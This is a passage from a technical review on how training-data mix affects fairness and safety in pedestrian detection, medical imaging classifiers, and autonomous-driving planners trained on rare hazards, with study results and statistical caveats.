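| Women | 7.8% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
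| Lighter-skinned | 6.2% | 54.1% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned | 3.6% | 55.8% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The general-purpose detectors missed fewer people in every group than the pedestrian-specific ones did, but they missed children 3.7 times as often as adults. For the pedestrian-specific detectors, the ratio was 1.4. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for adults, at 5%, but missed 27% of children.

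At night, the detectors missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults, a gap of 25.5 points, compared with 22.5 points by day. But the ratio between the two rates was lower at night, at 1.7 compared with 2.2, so whether detection was less fair at night depends on the measure. Only 68 of the 591 children with age labels were in the night-only dataset. The published night miss rates for children are all multiples of 1/71, so the night images probably included 71 children in total. With a sample that small, chance could move a single detector's miss rate for children by about 11 points either way. The night gap is too large to be due to chance, but the three-point difference from daytime could easily be.

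The result for women is more reliable, because the night-only dataset included 1,318 women and 1,265 men. By day, the detectors missed almost equal shares of each. At night, they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. A team that compared miss rates by gender only across all its images would probably overlook this nighttime gap.

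None of this shows what the training mix contributed, because Li and colleagues tested finished detectors and retrained none of them. They also repeated the age comparison with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults in the test images, and the gap stayed about the same. This shows that the measurement is stable, but not how changing the share of adults in the training data would affect the gap.

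### Does body size explain the gap?

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. They show that missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes and that children do too. But they don't compare children with adults who are far enough away to have boxes of the same height, which would be a more direct test. If the detectors missed those adults just as often, size would explain the gap, and the team might do as well by collecting more images of distant adults or using a sharper camera.

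Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, did control for size, though they studied posture and had no age labels. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using marked joints to determine each person's posture. On average, the detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. The researchers then repeated the tests on people more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept its direction, and each average changed by less than 1.5 points.

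So factors other than size also make a person hard to detect. Size could still be the main reason for the age gap, which at 20 points is much larger than these gaps. But children may also differ from adults in posture, proportions, or how much of them is in view. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. A parked car that hides an adult's legs could hide most of a small child.

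The posture results also suggest that detectors don't always do best on whatever is most common. Pedestrians with straight arms were three times as common in these images as those with bent arms, yet the detectors missed them more often. The detectors also did worse on pedestrians seen from the side than on those seen from behind, though side views were slightly more common. The detectors were trained on other datasets, where the proportions may differ, but it would be surprising if most people there had bent arms.

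For one comparison in this study, the researchers further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, on CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset from German streets. When they counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75, the gap for legs fell from 12.6 points to 6.8 and the gap for arms from 7.7 to 4.3, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The new data changed which people the detector missed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because the researchers added a whole dataset and did not vary the share of any one posture.

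Some unequal treatment could also arise after detection, where changing the detector's training mix would not remove it. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested language models that decide whether a car should yield. The models received written descriptions of street scenes, some of which included the pedestrian's age, gender, skin tone or disability. The descriptions stated that a pedestrian was present, so any bias in the answers couldn't come from a missed detection.

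### Balancing cyclists, motorcycles and cars

Researchers have done more retraining to balance classes of road user. Some of these experiments produced large gains, but most changed several things at once.

Shrivastava, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DatasetEquity*, gave more weight to images that look unusual. The researchers, who work at Ford, had software group the training images by appearance and then multiplied each image's loss by

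weight = (η + (1 − p)^γ) / (η + 1)

where p is the size of the image's group divided by the size of the largest group, and η and γ are settings that the developer chooses. With the values they used for their main test, η = 1 and γ = 5, images in the largest group had a weight of 0.5 and images in very small groups had a weight close to 1. No image could therefore count more than twice as much as another.

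The test used KITTI, a small driving dataset whose training images contain 28,742 cars, 4,487 pedestrians and 1,627 cyclists. The detector had the hard task of placing objects in three dimensions from a single camera. At medium difficulty, average precision for cyclists, measured in bird's-eye view, rose from 1.99% to 6.11%, which is still so low that the detector is nearly useless for finding them. For pedestrians it barely moved, from 10.85% to 10.77%, and for cars it fell from 22.56% to 21.37%. Car scores on KITTI's test images fell by between 1% and 9% of their original value, depending on the difficulty and the measure. In a separate run scored on validation images, they rose by between 1% and 10%, so the effect on car detection is uncertain.

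On the much larger nuScenes dataset, the same method added little. For one detector already trained with Zhu and colleagues' class-balanced copying, it raised mean average precision only from 32.5% to 32.9%. Without the copying, the new weights lowered mean average precision from 32.0% to 31.1%, although they improved a composite score that also covers speed and orientation. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the copying had already captured much of the available benefit.

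Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024) also used nuScenes in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*. They weighted pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by the inverse of each class's share of the labels, so an error on a cyclist counted nearly nine times as much as an error on a pedestrian. They also copied rare examples, discarded common ones, and rotated and flipped images. Average overlap between predicted and true boxes rose from 71.3% to 75.6% for one network and from 74.9% to 79.2% for another. These figures are averages over the three classes, so they don't show whether cyclists gained more than pedestrians. They also don't show which of the changes helped.

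Their other results suggest that the number of labels is only part of the problem. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of labels for cyclists (17,060) and motorcyclists (16,779), but in normal conditions one of their networks scored 53.6% for cyclists and 76.4% for motorcyclists. At night those scores fell to 8.3% and 40.7%, while the score for pedestrians fell only from 86.1% to 78.5%. A shortage of labels probably isn't why the network did so much worse on cyclists than on motorcyclists. Katare and colleagues observe that equal numbers of samples don't guarantee that a network learns each class equally well.

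Class weights can also work against a demographic group. nuScenes has 1,934 labels for children, or 0.28% of the total. The experiment seems to have left them out, because its figure for pedestrians, 149,921, is the number of adults. If a team used the same formula but counted children as pedestrians, each child would have the lowest weight of any road user in the calculation, even though the dataset has almost nine times as many labels for cyclists as for children.

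### When discarding goes too far

In *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users*, Brown, Berrio Perez and colleagues (2025) removed whole classes from the training data. Mean average precision was 48.1% with every class, 51.7% with seven, and 27.3% with only pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and scooters. They attribute the drop to 27.3% to a severe shortage of training examples. Cars, trucks and buses made up 33,075 of the 38,714 labels in the seven-class training set, so removing them discarded 85% of the labels.

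The removal, however, left the number of vulnerable road users unchanged, at 4,880 pedestrians, 580 cyclists, 176 motorcycles and 3 scooters. If the detector did get worse at finding them, the vehicle labels must have helped it learn about people too, which is possible because a detector has to learn what isn't a person. But some of the drop probably comes from the averaging, since the seven-class score includes cars, which detectors usually find easily, and the four-class score doesn't. The figures for the full set are even harder to compare, because they match an earlier run that apparently used only 500 images, not 4,000.

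Brown and colleagues then kept the seven classes and gave more weight to errors on rare ones. Recall rose from 46.2% to 48.0%. (The paper's text gives a much larger gain, starting from 30.0%, apparently because the baseline figures are in the wrong columns of a table.) On thermal images, recall rose from 28.7% to 63.8%, but the weighting may explain only part of this gain. The improved figures are identical to those of their final thermal model, which also trained with fewer classes and with fewer than half as many labels for cars and pedestrians.

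The same study comes close to testing balance and hazard coverage together. Keeping the detector's class weights, the researchers added artificial rain, fog, snow, blur and noise to the training images. Recall on ordinary images fell from 48.0% to 42.3% with light alterations and to 38.9% with heavier ones. In one example image, the detector trained with light alterations found pedestrians in snow that the original detector missed. The researchers think this resilience is worth a lower benchmark score, but one image can't show how often it would help. Because every run used the same class weights, the experiment also doesn't show whether the weights made the drop in recall larger or smaller.

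### Retraining with more children or wheelchair users

No published experiment seems to have retrained a pedestrian detector with different shares of children or wheelchair users while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The 2019 weighting experiment is still the closest to such a test for darker-skinned pedestrians.

Suitable data on wheelchair users has been scarce. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images that covers only indoor settings such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) introduces more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids and applies seven detection methods to them. *DiverSim* (Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues, 2025) offers a simulator in which a developer can set the weather, the time of day and the pedestrians' mobility needs. A team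 could use tools like these to vary the share of wheelchair users directly, but the tools don't yet show what effect that would have.

The closest recent experiment with children used faces rather than pedestrians. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a system that estimates age from faces, with about 1.13 million labeled faces available for training. Its developers tried oversampling children tenfold while still training on all ages, but the system's estimates for adults worsened faster than its estimates for children improved, so they abandoned this approach. Training on children alone also seemed to fail, until the developers discovered that they had been testing the system on all ages and that its estimates for children had been improving throughout.

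Estimating age from a face is a different task from finding a person in a street, so pedestrian detectors may not show the same tradeoff. A proper test would keep the number of people in the training data constant, vary the share who are children, and compare children with adults whose bounding boxes are the same height. It would also need many more children in the test images than researchers have had. To reliably detect a fall in the miss rate from 44% to 39%, a team would need about 1,500 children for each detector, or fewer if it tested both on the same children. Li and colleagues had 591 from four datasets combined.

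## When a group's share of the data affects its error

Adding examples of a group doesn't always help that group. Some networks read X-rays of older patients equally well whether or not they trained on any, so equalizing ages in their training data would achieve nothing. The scaling model can describe this case with an own-group term of zero, but a team needs to know which groups this applies to before buying the data.

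### Eleven mixes of the same size

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues studied when a group's share of the data affects its error, using four datasets: handwritten digits colored red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. In each, a network answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray showed fluid around the lungs or whether a comment was toxic. The researchers first trained the network on a random sample, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eleven sets of equal size. One group's share of these sets ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They repeated this for several ways of dividing each dataset into two groups.

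To summarize each result, they fitted a straight line to a group's accuracy against its share of the data. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group goes from none of the data to all of it. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups.

| Data | Groups | Whole network fine-tuned | Last layer only |
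|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Male / female | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Front / side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable / fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Under / over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Male / female | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The source of the skin photographs mattered most. A network was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source when it had trained on none of them. Age made almost no difference on the X-rays. Random halves of the skin and comment data gave slopes of up to 1 point in either direction, so a slope that small in those datasets could be noise.

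Sex mattered for skin lesions but hardly at all for X-rays, so a team can't assume that a result for one task holds for another. The straight lines also miss a change in slope near the ends of the range. Below 10% and above 90%, the loss changed about twice as fast as it did overall, which suggests that the first few examples of a group help the most. The researchers also tried the scaling model, but its constants were very unstable. For one X-ray view, the exponent was 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.34.

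### Three common predictors

Alloula and colleagues tested three factors that developers often expect to determine which groups gain most from extra data, and none reliably predicted how much a group's loss fell as its share rose across the three real datasets. The factors were whether the group was scarce in earlier training, whether the network began by doing badly on it, and whether one answer was much more common than the other within it. For example, patients with support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, made up only about a fifth of the X-rays in the initial training, yet a larger share of them in fine-tuning brought no clear improvement.

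The predictors did work on some of the data, though. In the comments data, the correlation with sensitivity was 0.93 for initial accuracy and 0.95 in absolute value for class imbalance, but there were only 12 groups. On the X-rays, initial accuracy had a moderate correlation of 0.52. On the skin lesions, no predictor's correlation was above about 0.1. So the usual rules sometimes work, but a team can't know in advance whether they will work on its own data.

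The colored digits are the clearest evidence against all three. The network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers divided the digits by color and by whether they were low or high. On either division, the two groups were equally common in the initial training, equally easy for the network at the start, and equally split between odd and even. Yet accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when their share shrank, while accuracy on each color hardly changed with its share. Training on red 7s probably helps the network recognize green 7s, but it doesn't teach the network what a 2 looks like.

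### How far apart the network places two groups

The researchers propose the latent separation hypothesis as an explanation. A latent representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Their X-ray network reduced each image to 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computed the answer from those numbers alone. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar numbers, a last layer that works for men should also work for women, so replacing some of the men with women in the training data should change little. But if front and side views produce different numbers, the last layer needs examples of both.

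To measure the difference, the researchers took images with the same correct answer and looked at one of the 1,024 numbers at a time. They sorted its values into 50 bins for each group and calculated the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_b |p(b) − q(b)|

Here p(b) and q(b) are the shares of each group that fall in bin b. The distance is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. With two bins, if 60% of the men and 40% of the women fell in the first, the distance would be 0.2. The researchers averaged this distance over all the numbers and both answers. They compared only images with the same answer, so a group didn't count as distant just because more of its members were ill.

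Low and high digits were 0.17 apart, about twice the distance between red and green ones. In each of the three real datasets, groups that were further apart were also more sensitive to their share of the data. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. A correlation of 0.33 is weak, and initial accuracy had predicted sensitivity just as well on the comments. The measure also overstates distance in small samples. Even random halves of the 1,000 skin lesion test photographs were more than 0.25 apart.

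To test whether the correlation between distance and sensitivity is causal, the researchers added a penalty during an X-ray network's initial training that pushed the groups' representations together. This reduced the distance by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share on its accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. But the network's overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a less accurate network might be less sensitive for reasons other than the distance.

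### What the theorem proves

The hypothesis has a partial proof. Suppose that the representation is fixed and a developer retrains only the last layer, on two datasets that differ only in their group shares. Suppose also that, for each correct answer, the two groups' representations are no more than ε apart. The last layer divides the space of possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Wherever the border runs, a group's chance of landing on the correct side is within ε of the chance for everyone. This is true of both versions of the last layer, so

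|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, the group's accuracy can change by at most 11 points. This limit is loose, since the slopes for last-layer retraining were all 2 points or less.

The theorem proves that a group's share matters little when the groups are close together. The idea that the share matters when they are far apart is still a hypothesis, supported by correlations. The ε in the theorem also covers all 1,024 numbers jointly, while the researchers measured each number separately and averaged the results. Two groups could look alike on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, so a small measured distance is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a small ε. Fine-tuning the whole network can also change the representations. The distances stayed roughly constant across data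 mixes in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they always will.

### Choosing X-rays for two large models

Alloula and colleagues then used the distance to decide which data to balance. They took the image-reading parts of two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far apart each model placed different groups of patients and images. Groups defined by how the X-ray was taken were furthest apart, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Under the hypothesis, a team should therefore balance the type of scanner and the angle of view first.

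They tested this by training a new last layer on 16,000 X-rays in different mixes. Balancing the data by scanner or view raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which also adjusts some inner layers, gave similar results for CheXagent. Both models separated patients by age and gender more than the smaller X-ray network had, probably because a general-purpose model has to record more about each image. A team would therefore have to remeasure the distances whenever it changed models.

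The method ranks the groups worth balancing but doesn't give the best share for each. The researchers think a precise recommendation, such as 35% women and 65% men, would be unreliable.

### Studies in which balancing helped

Other researchers have found large gains from simple balancing. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded data until all groups were the same size, average worst-group accuracy across four datasets rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Sampling equally from every group without discarding data gave 78.4%.

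But their groups were combinations of an attribute and a correct answer. In their data, 16% of the online comments that mentioned an identity such as a religion were toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so the mention was a misleading clue, as gender was in the celebrity photographs. Equalizing all four combinations removed that clue, and worst-group accuracy on the comments rose from 61.3% to 71.8%. Alloula and colleagues also balanced groups, but they changed only how many comments mentioned an identity, which left the link between the mention and toxicity in place.

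Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) used the same four datasets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They kept the amount of data constant while varying the smaller groups from 5% of the size of the larger ones to equal size. Retraining the last layer on new data generally helped the worst group only if the new data was better balanced than the old. The exception was a dataset of sentence pairs, where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. So balance can strongly affect the last layer when there is a misleading clue to unlearn. This is compatible with the theorem, because a network that has learned the clue probably places the groups far apart, although Hill and colleagues didn't measure the distance.

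A misleading clue can't explain every disagreement. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease. Their chest X-ray networks still did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. Results for a sex that supplied 25% of the images were significantly worse than with a balanced set, but raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant further gain. These networks had previously trained only on everyday photographs, so they learned about X-rays entirely from the skewed mix. Alloula and colleagues' network had already trained on 33,237 X-rays of both sexes, which may be why the later mix mattered so little. Alloula and colleagues also tested only one condition, while Larrazabal and colleagues tested fourteen.

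The effect of a group's share does seem to depend on the disease. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reused the two X-ray collections that Larrazabal and colleagues had studied. They kept one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. The share of women in the training data strongly affected results for some diseases but couldn't explain all the gaps between men and women. For collapsed lungs, networks trained on one collection did better on men even when every training image showed a woman, and the pattern reversed in the other collection. Cropping out the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, didn't close the gap. Weng and colleagues suspect the cause is specific to each collection, such as wrong labels or differences in image quality.

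In theory, whether a group's share of the data affects its error depends on the assumptions. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that unequal group sizes alone can create a gap between groups that grows at least in proportion to the imbalance. One condition is that, near the border between "yes" and "no", members of the smaller group are more likely to be a "yes" than members of the larger group with the same features. If people with the same features are equally likely to be a "yes" in both groups, changing the groups' shares doesn't change the ideal classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a simple linear classifier, discarding data to equalize the groups can lower the worst group's error if extreme examples are fairly common.

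Balancing can also shift harm from one group to another. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated groups that differed in size and in their rates of an event, such as an illness. Under some conditions, weighting stopped a model from underestimating one group's risk but made it underestimate another's.

### Spending the budget where shares matter

A team with 10,000 places in its training set that wants to raise children from 3% of the people to 50% would need to give them 4,700 more places, which could have gone to hazards. If detection of children depended on their share as weakly as the X-ray results for men and women did, it would improve by about 0.2 points. If it depended on their share as strongly as the skin photograph results depended on the photographs' source, it would improve by about 6 points. In the first case, the places should almost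 certainly go to hazards. In the second, using them for hazards would leave children with a serious and avoidable disadvantage.

This comparison combines separate results, because in the experiments the places in the training data always went to another group, never to hazard examples. It also assumes that error changes linearly with a group's share of the data. If the first examples reduce error the most, that is another reason to set a minimum for every group, even one whose error seems insensitive to its share.

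Broad groups can also hide differences within them. Alloula and colleagues point out that a network may be insensitive to the share of white and non-white patients but sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group. Similarly, "children" covers both toddlers and thirteen-year-olds. A detector might represent children and adults similarly by day but not at night, so the team should measure the distance in each cell it cares about. The researchers warn that others could misuse their finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups. Even if a group's share of the training data doesn't matter, a team needs enough test images of that group to measure how well the system works for it.

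### The untested case of pedestrians

Nobody seems to have measured this distance in a pedestrian detector and then varied the groups' shares with the total fixed. Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Age Should Not Matter*. They added mirror images of the children in a small training set and compared miss rates before and after. The miss rate for adults fell by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points in all three versions of the detector. The rate for children stayed at 19.2% in two versions and fell from 17.3% to 15.4% in the third. A two-dimensional plot of the detector's features showed no clear division between adults and children, as the latent separation hypothesis would predict.

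Kogure and colleagues have too little evidence to conclude that developers needn't worry about the number of children in the data. The published miss rates for children are all multiples of 1/52, so the test set probably contained 52 children, and the only improvement amounts to one fewer missed child. Mirror images also add no new children.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *WIDER-FAIR*, a study of face detection. They removed one group at a time from the training data while keeping the number of images constant. The detector found 83.5% of Black faces in the test when trained without Black faces, compared with 85.7% when trained without Asian faces and 86.5% when trained without Indian faces. Removing Asian or Indian faces didn't reduce detection of those groups. Removing women lowered detection of women from 76.0% to 74.5%, and removing men lowered detection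 of men from 73.0% to 71.1%. So in detection too, a group's share can matter for some groups and not others, though even complete removal lowered detection by at most three points. Moussi and colleagues didn't measure how similarly the detector represented the groups. In Wilson and colleagues' pedestrian detection experiment, extra loss weight on darker-skinned people helped lighter-skinned people almost as much, which would make sense if the detector represents both groups similarly.

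A direct test could use the images in which Li and colleagues labeled people by age. A team would run a trained detector on those images, extract its representation of each person, and measure the distance between the representations of children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height. Random groups of the same sizes would show how much distance to expect by chance. The team would then retrain the detector on different mixes of children and adults and check whether a small distance predicts a small change in the miss rate for children.

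Testing every share of children from 0% to 100% isn't practical with only 591 labeled children. If the team kept half of them for testing, an all-child training set would contain about 300 people. The team could instead use sets of 3,000 people and raise the share of children from 0% to 10%, where the earlier experiments suggest the effect is strongest. They would have to add and remove whole images, because leaving a child in an image without a label would train the detector to treat children as background.

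## What happens when driving data is enriched with rare hazards

A team can vary the share of children in a training set by counting people, but it has to define a hazard before it can vary the share of hazards. Researchers have defined hazards in very different ways. None of the experiments below also varied the share of a demographic group, so any conclusions about fairness drawn from them are inferences.

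### How researchers find the clips

Huang and colleagues built nuReasoning from the driving logs of Motional, a self-driving company. They cut the logs into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds and gave the front-camera images to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that processes both images and text. For each clip, the model described the scene and the car's behavior, listed anything unusual, judged whether that had affected the car's driving, and gave a score from 1 to 10. A clip scored 3 or 4 if it showed an odd object that didn't affect the car. Only clips that scored at least 5, in which the car had clearly reacted, went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them and discarded the rest.

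For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues relied more on rules. Waymo's software had already labeled its logs with other road users' positions and predicted movements, so the researchers could search for events such as a vehicle cutting sharply into the car's lane. They sorted the results into eleven categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, maneuvers on single-lane roads, maneuvers on multi-lane roads, a hand-picked "spotlight" group, and everything else. For the spotlight group, they used Gemini to search for particular unusual objects. Human reviewers rejected a much larger share of the clips than nuReasoning's experts did, though the two teams applied different standards.

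Both methods could overlook the people whom detectors miss. Suppose a child steps off the curb and a car that is driving itself continues because its detector missed the child. The car didn't react, so nuReasoning's rule would treat the clip as ordinary driving. Waymo's rules have a similar weakness, since a search for pedestrians can find only those the labeling software detected. That software can process recordings afterward, so it may miss fewer people than the car did. But detectors miss children more often than adults, so a hazard set may contain too few of the examples of children that detectors need, though nobody seems to have checked.

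### Rare, difficult and dangerous

A rare event isn't necessarily difficult. A horse in a field beside a highway is unusual, but the driver doesn't have to do anything about it. A left turn across heavy traffic is difficult, and drivers make one every day. Work zones are more like the left turn. Huang and colleagues have so many work zones partly because they appear often in the logs.

Difficult clips aren't always dangerous. In the finished nuReasoning dataset, 81.3% of the clips scored 5 or 6, meaning the car needed to make a clear response but faced no immediate conflict. Another 18.3% scored 7 or 8. Only 0.4%, or about 80 of the 20,000 clips, scored 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards.

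Difficulty also depends on the planner. In *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran their own planner through 50,000 recorded clips in simulation and kept those in which it risked a collision or made poor progress. During training, they also discarded clips in which repeated attempts all ended about equally well or badly. Such clips are too easy or too hard to be useful, because the planner learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. This filtering raised the share of test drives that covered the full assigned distance from 66.2% to 72.8%, while the collision rate barely changed (34.0% before, 33.7% after).

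### When work zones dominate the hazards

Collecting hazards creates a new imbalance among hazard types. Work zones make up 42.8% of nuReasoning's training clips. To test whether this was harmful, Huang and colleagues removed work-zone clips at random until they made up 20%, then retrained two models on the remaining clips.

One was a planner that predicts the car's path over the next five seconds. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the average over all test clips of

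100 × collision avoidance × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded driving)

where each part runs from 0 to 1. A path that hits another road user through the planner's own fault scores zero, however smooth it is. With fewer work zones, the planner's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. When the researchers trained the original version three times, its score had a standard deviation of only 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of five points.

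But the researchers didn't replace the clips they removed. The training set had about 17,000 clips, of which about 7,300 showed work zones. Reducing that share to 20% means deleting about 4,800 clips, or 28% of the set. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data.

The other model answered questions about the scenes. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly before and after the cap, separately for work zones and everything else.

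| Type of question | Work zones | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position of an object | 46.6 → 35.2 | 46.0 → 33.0 |
| Other geometry, multiple choice | 93.1 → 90.2 | 91.8 → 88.9 |
| Motion, multiple choice | 92.6 → 92.3 | 91.6 → 91.2 |
| Driving decisions | 79.4 → 79.1 | 77.0 → 77.1 |
| Risks of alternative actions | 80.3 → 79.1 | 87.5 → 86.2 |

Other scenes rose from 57% to 80% of the training clips, but the model improved on them only in driving decisions, by a negligible 0.1 points. It lost 13 points on locating objects in those scenes. The number of clips from those scenes hadn't changed, so in the scaling model of Rolf and colleagues, only the shared term could cause that loss. Work zones lost two-thirds of their own clips and did no worse than the rest, so their own-group term must be small for this task. Work-zone clips may mainly teach general skills, such as judging where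 things are, but the smaller set may also have meant fewer training steps, which could have had the same effect.

The planner's score isn't available by type of scene. The published averages imply that work zones supplied about 58% of the test questions on driving decisions, and much of the planner's five-point loss could therefore come from them. A fairer test would replace the deleted clips with 4,800 clips of other hazards. Huang and colleagues don't rule out that this replacement would help.

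The cap experiment had no ordinary driving in its test set, but Xu and colleagues included some in another experiment. They tested a planner trained only on nuReasoning on NAVSIM, a benchmark they describe as mostly routine driving. It scored 72.73, compared with 81.95 for a planner trained on NAVSIM. On nuReasoning's hazards, the planner trained on NAVSIM scored 52.63, compared with 64.98 for one trained on the hazards with the same kind of labels. Neither dataset could replace the other, but they also differ in their sensors, so these gaps don't measure the effect of hazard training alone.

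More labels can sometimes substitute for more clips. When Huang and colleagues added written explanations of the scene, the decision and the alternatives to the same training clips, the planner's score rose from 64.98 to 73.09. That eight-point gain is larger than the loss from deleting 4,800 clips. A team with limited room for hazard clips in its training set could try adding explanations before asking to include more clips.

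### Raising the share of hazards at a fixed training length

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskStage*, varied the share of hazards without changing the amount of training. They rebuilt recorded nuScenes scenes in 3D, inserted another vehicle, and searched for a path that would make it collide with the car if the car drove as recorded. They kept a scene only if the car could escape. This gave them dangerous versions of 549 of the 700 training scenes.

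They then fine-tuned three planners on mixes in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples came from the dangerous version of the dataset. Every run used 160,032 examples. These percentages overstate the share of hazards because the researchers used ordinary renderings for the 151 scenes that had no dangerous version. Since they sampled scenes equally, about 78% of the examples in the "100%" mix came from dangerous scenes, as did about 20% in the "25%" mix.

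The table shows how often each planner's intended path over the next three seconds would hit another road user, in dangerous and ordinary test scenes. The driving score comes from ten simulated drives in which the planner controlled the car. It combines distance covered with safety and comfort, and a perfect score is 1.

| Planner and measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
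| UniAD, dangerous scenes | 19.28% | 17.62% | 18.06% | 17.01% | 16.94% |
| UniAD, ordinary scenes | 2.21% | 2.17% | 2.25% | 2.09% | 2.15% |
| UniAD, driving score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD, dangerous scenes | 21.37% | 20.02% | 20.02% | 19.84% | 19.53% |
| VAD, ordinary scenes | 2.05% | 1.97% | 1.99% | 1.98% | 1.76% |
| VAD, driving score | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
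| DiffusionDrive, dangerous scenes | 19.08% | 17.87% | 17.75% | 17.18% | 16.71% |
| DiffusionDrive, ordinary scenes | 1.72% | 1.39% | 1.52% | 1.29% | 1.29% |
| DiffusionDrive, driving score | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

In dangerous scenes, all three planners did best when trained with the most hazards. But between half and three-quarters of the improvement had already occurred at 25%, consistent with diminishing returns. Even with the best mix, the collision rate was about 17% or higher.

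The collision rates suggest that adding hazards to the training data did not worsen driving in ordinary scenes. The rates in those scenes were lower with every hazard mix than without hazards, except for UniAD at 50%. The planned paths also stayed about as close to the recorded driving as before. The average distance between the two at three seconds changed by no more than 9 centimeters.

When the planners actually drove, too many hazards in the training data seem to have hurt their performance. Driving scores peaked at 25% for UniAD and 50% for the other two, then fell. With no hazards, UniAD passed 81% of the comfort checks, which cover sharp acceleration and turning, but at 75% it passed only 40%. Its pass rate on collision checks fell from 75% with no hazards to 57% at 100%. Perhaps it had learned to brake and swerve for vehicles that weren't a threat. The other two planners drove about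 as smoothly as before, so this may be particular to UniAD.

Ten drives and one training run per mix are too few to establish the best share of hazards. UniAD's score fell to 0.238 at 75% and rose to 0.304 at 100%, which looks more like noise than a real difference. It is safer to conclude that a team can't choose the share from intended paths alone, because the largest share scored best on intended paths but not in the drives.

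Gao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between caution and progress. They had 10,000 training clips in which their planner risked a collision and 10,000 in which it made slow progress through traffic. Training only on the dangerous clips made the planner safer but slower. Training only on the slow-progress clips made it best at completing its route but much worse at avoiding collisions. A mix of both gave the best balance. If the mixed set combined all 20,000 clips, part of its advantage could come from its size.

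The training method also affects this tradeoff. In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues used simulation to train the path-proposing part of the planner to correct its own mistakes. The collision rate fell from 53.3% to 28.7%, but the share of drives that covered the full distance fell from 51.6% to 39.1%. Further training on human driving raised that share to 52.7%, but also raised the collision rate to 40.3%. When they also trained a second network to choose among the proposed paths, the collision rate fell to 23.4% and the share of full-distance drives rose to 73.6%. If hazard training makes a planner too cautious, changing the training method may therefore be a better fix than removing hazards from the data.

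### Hazards designed for one planner

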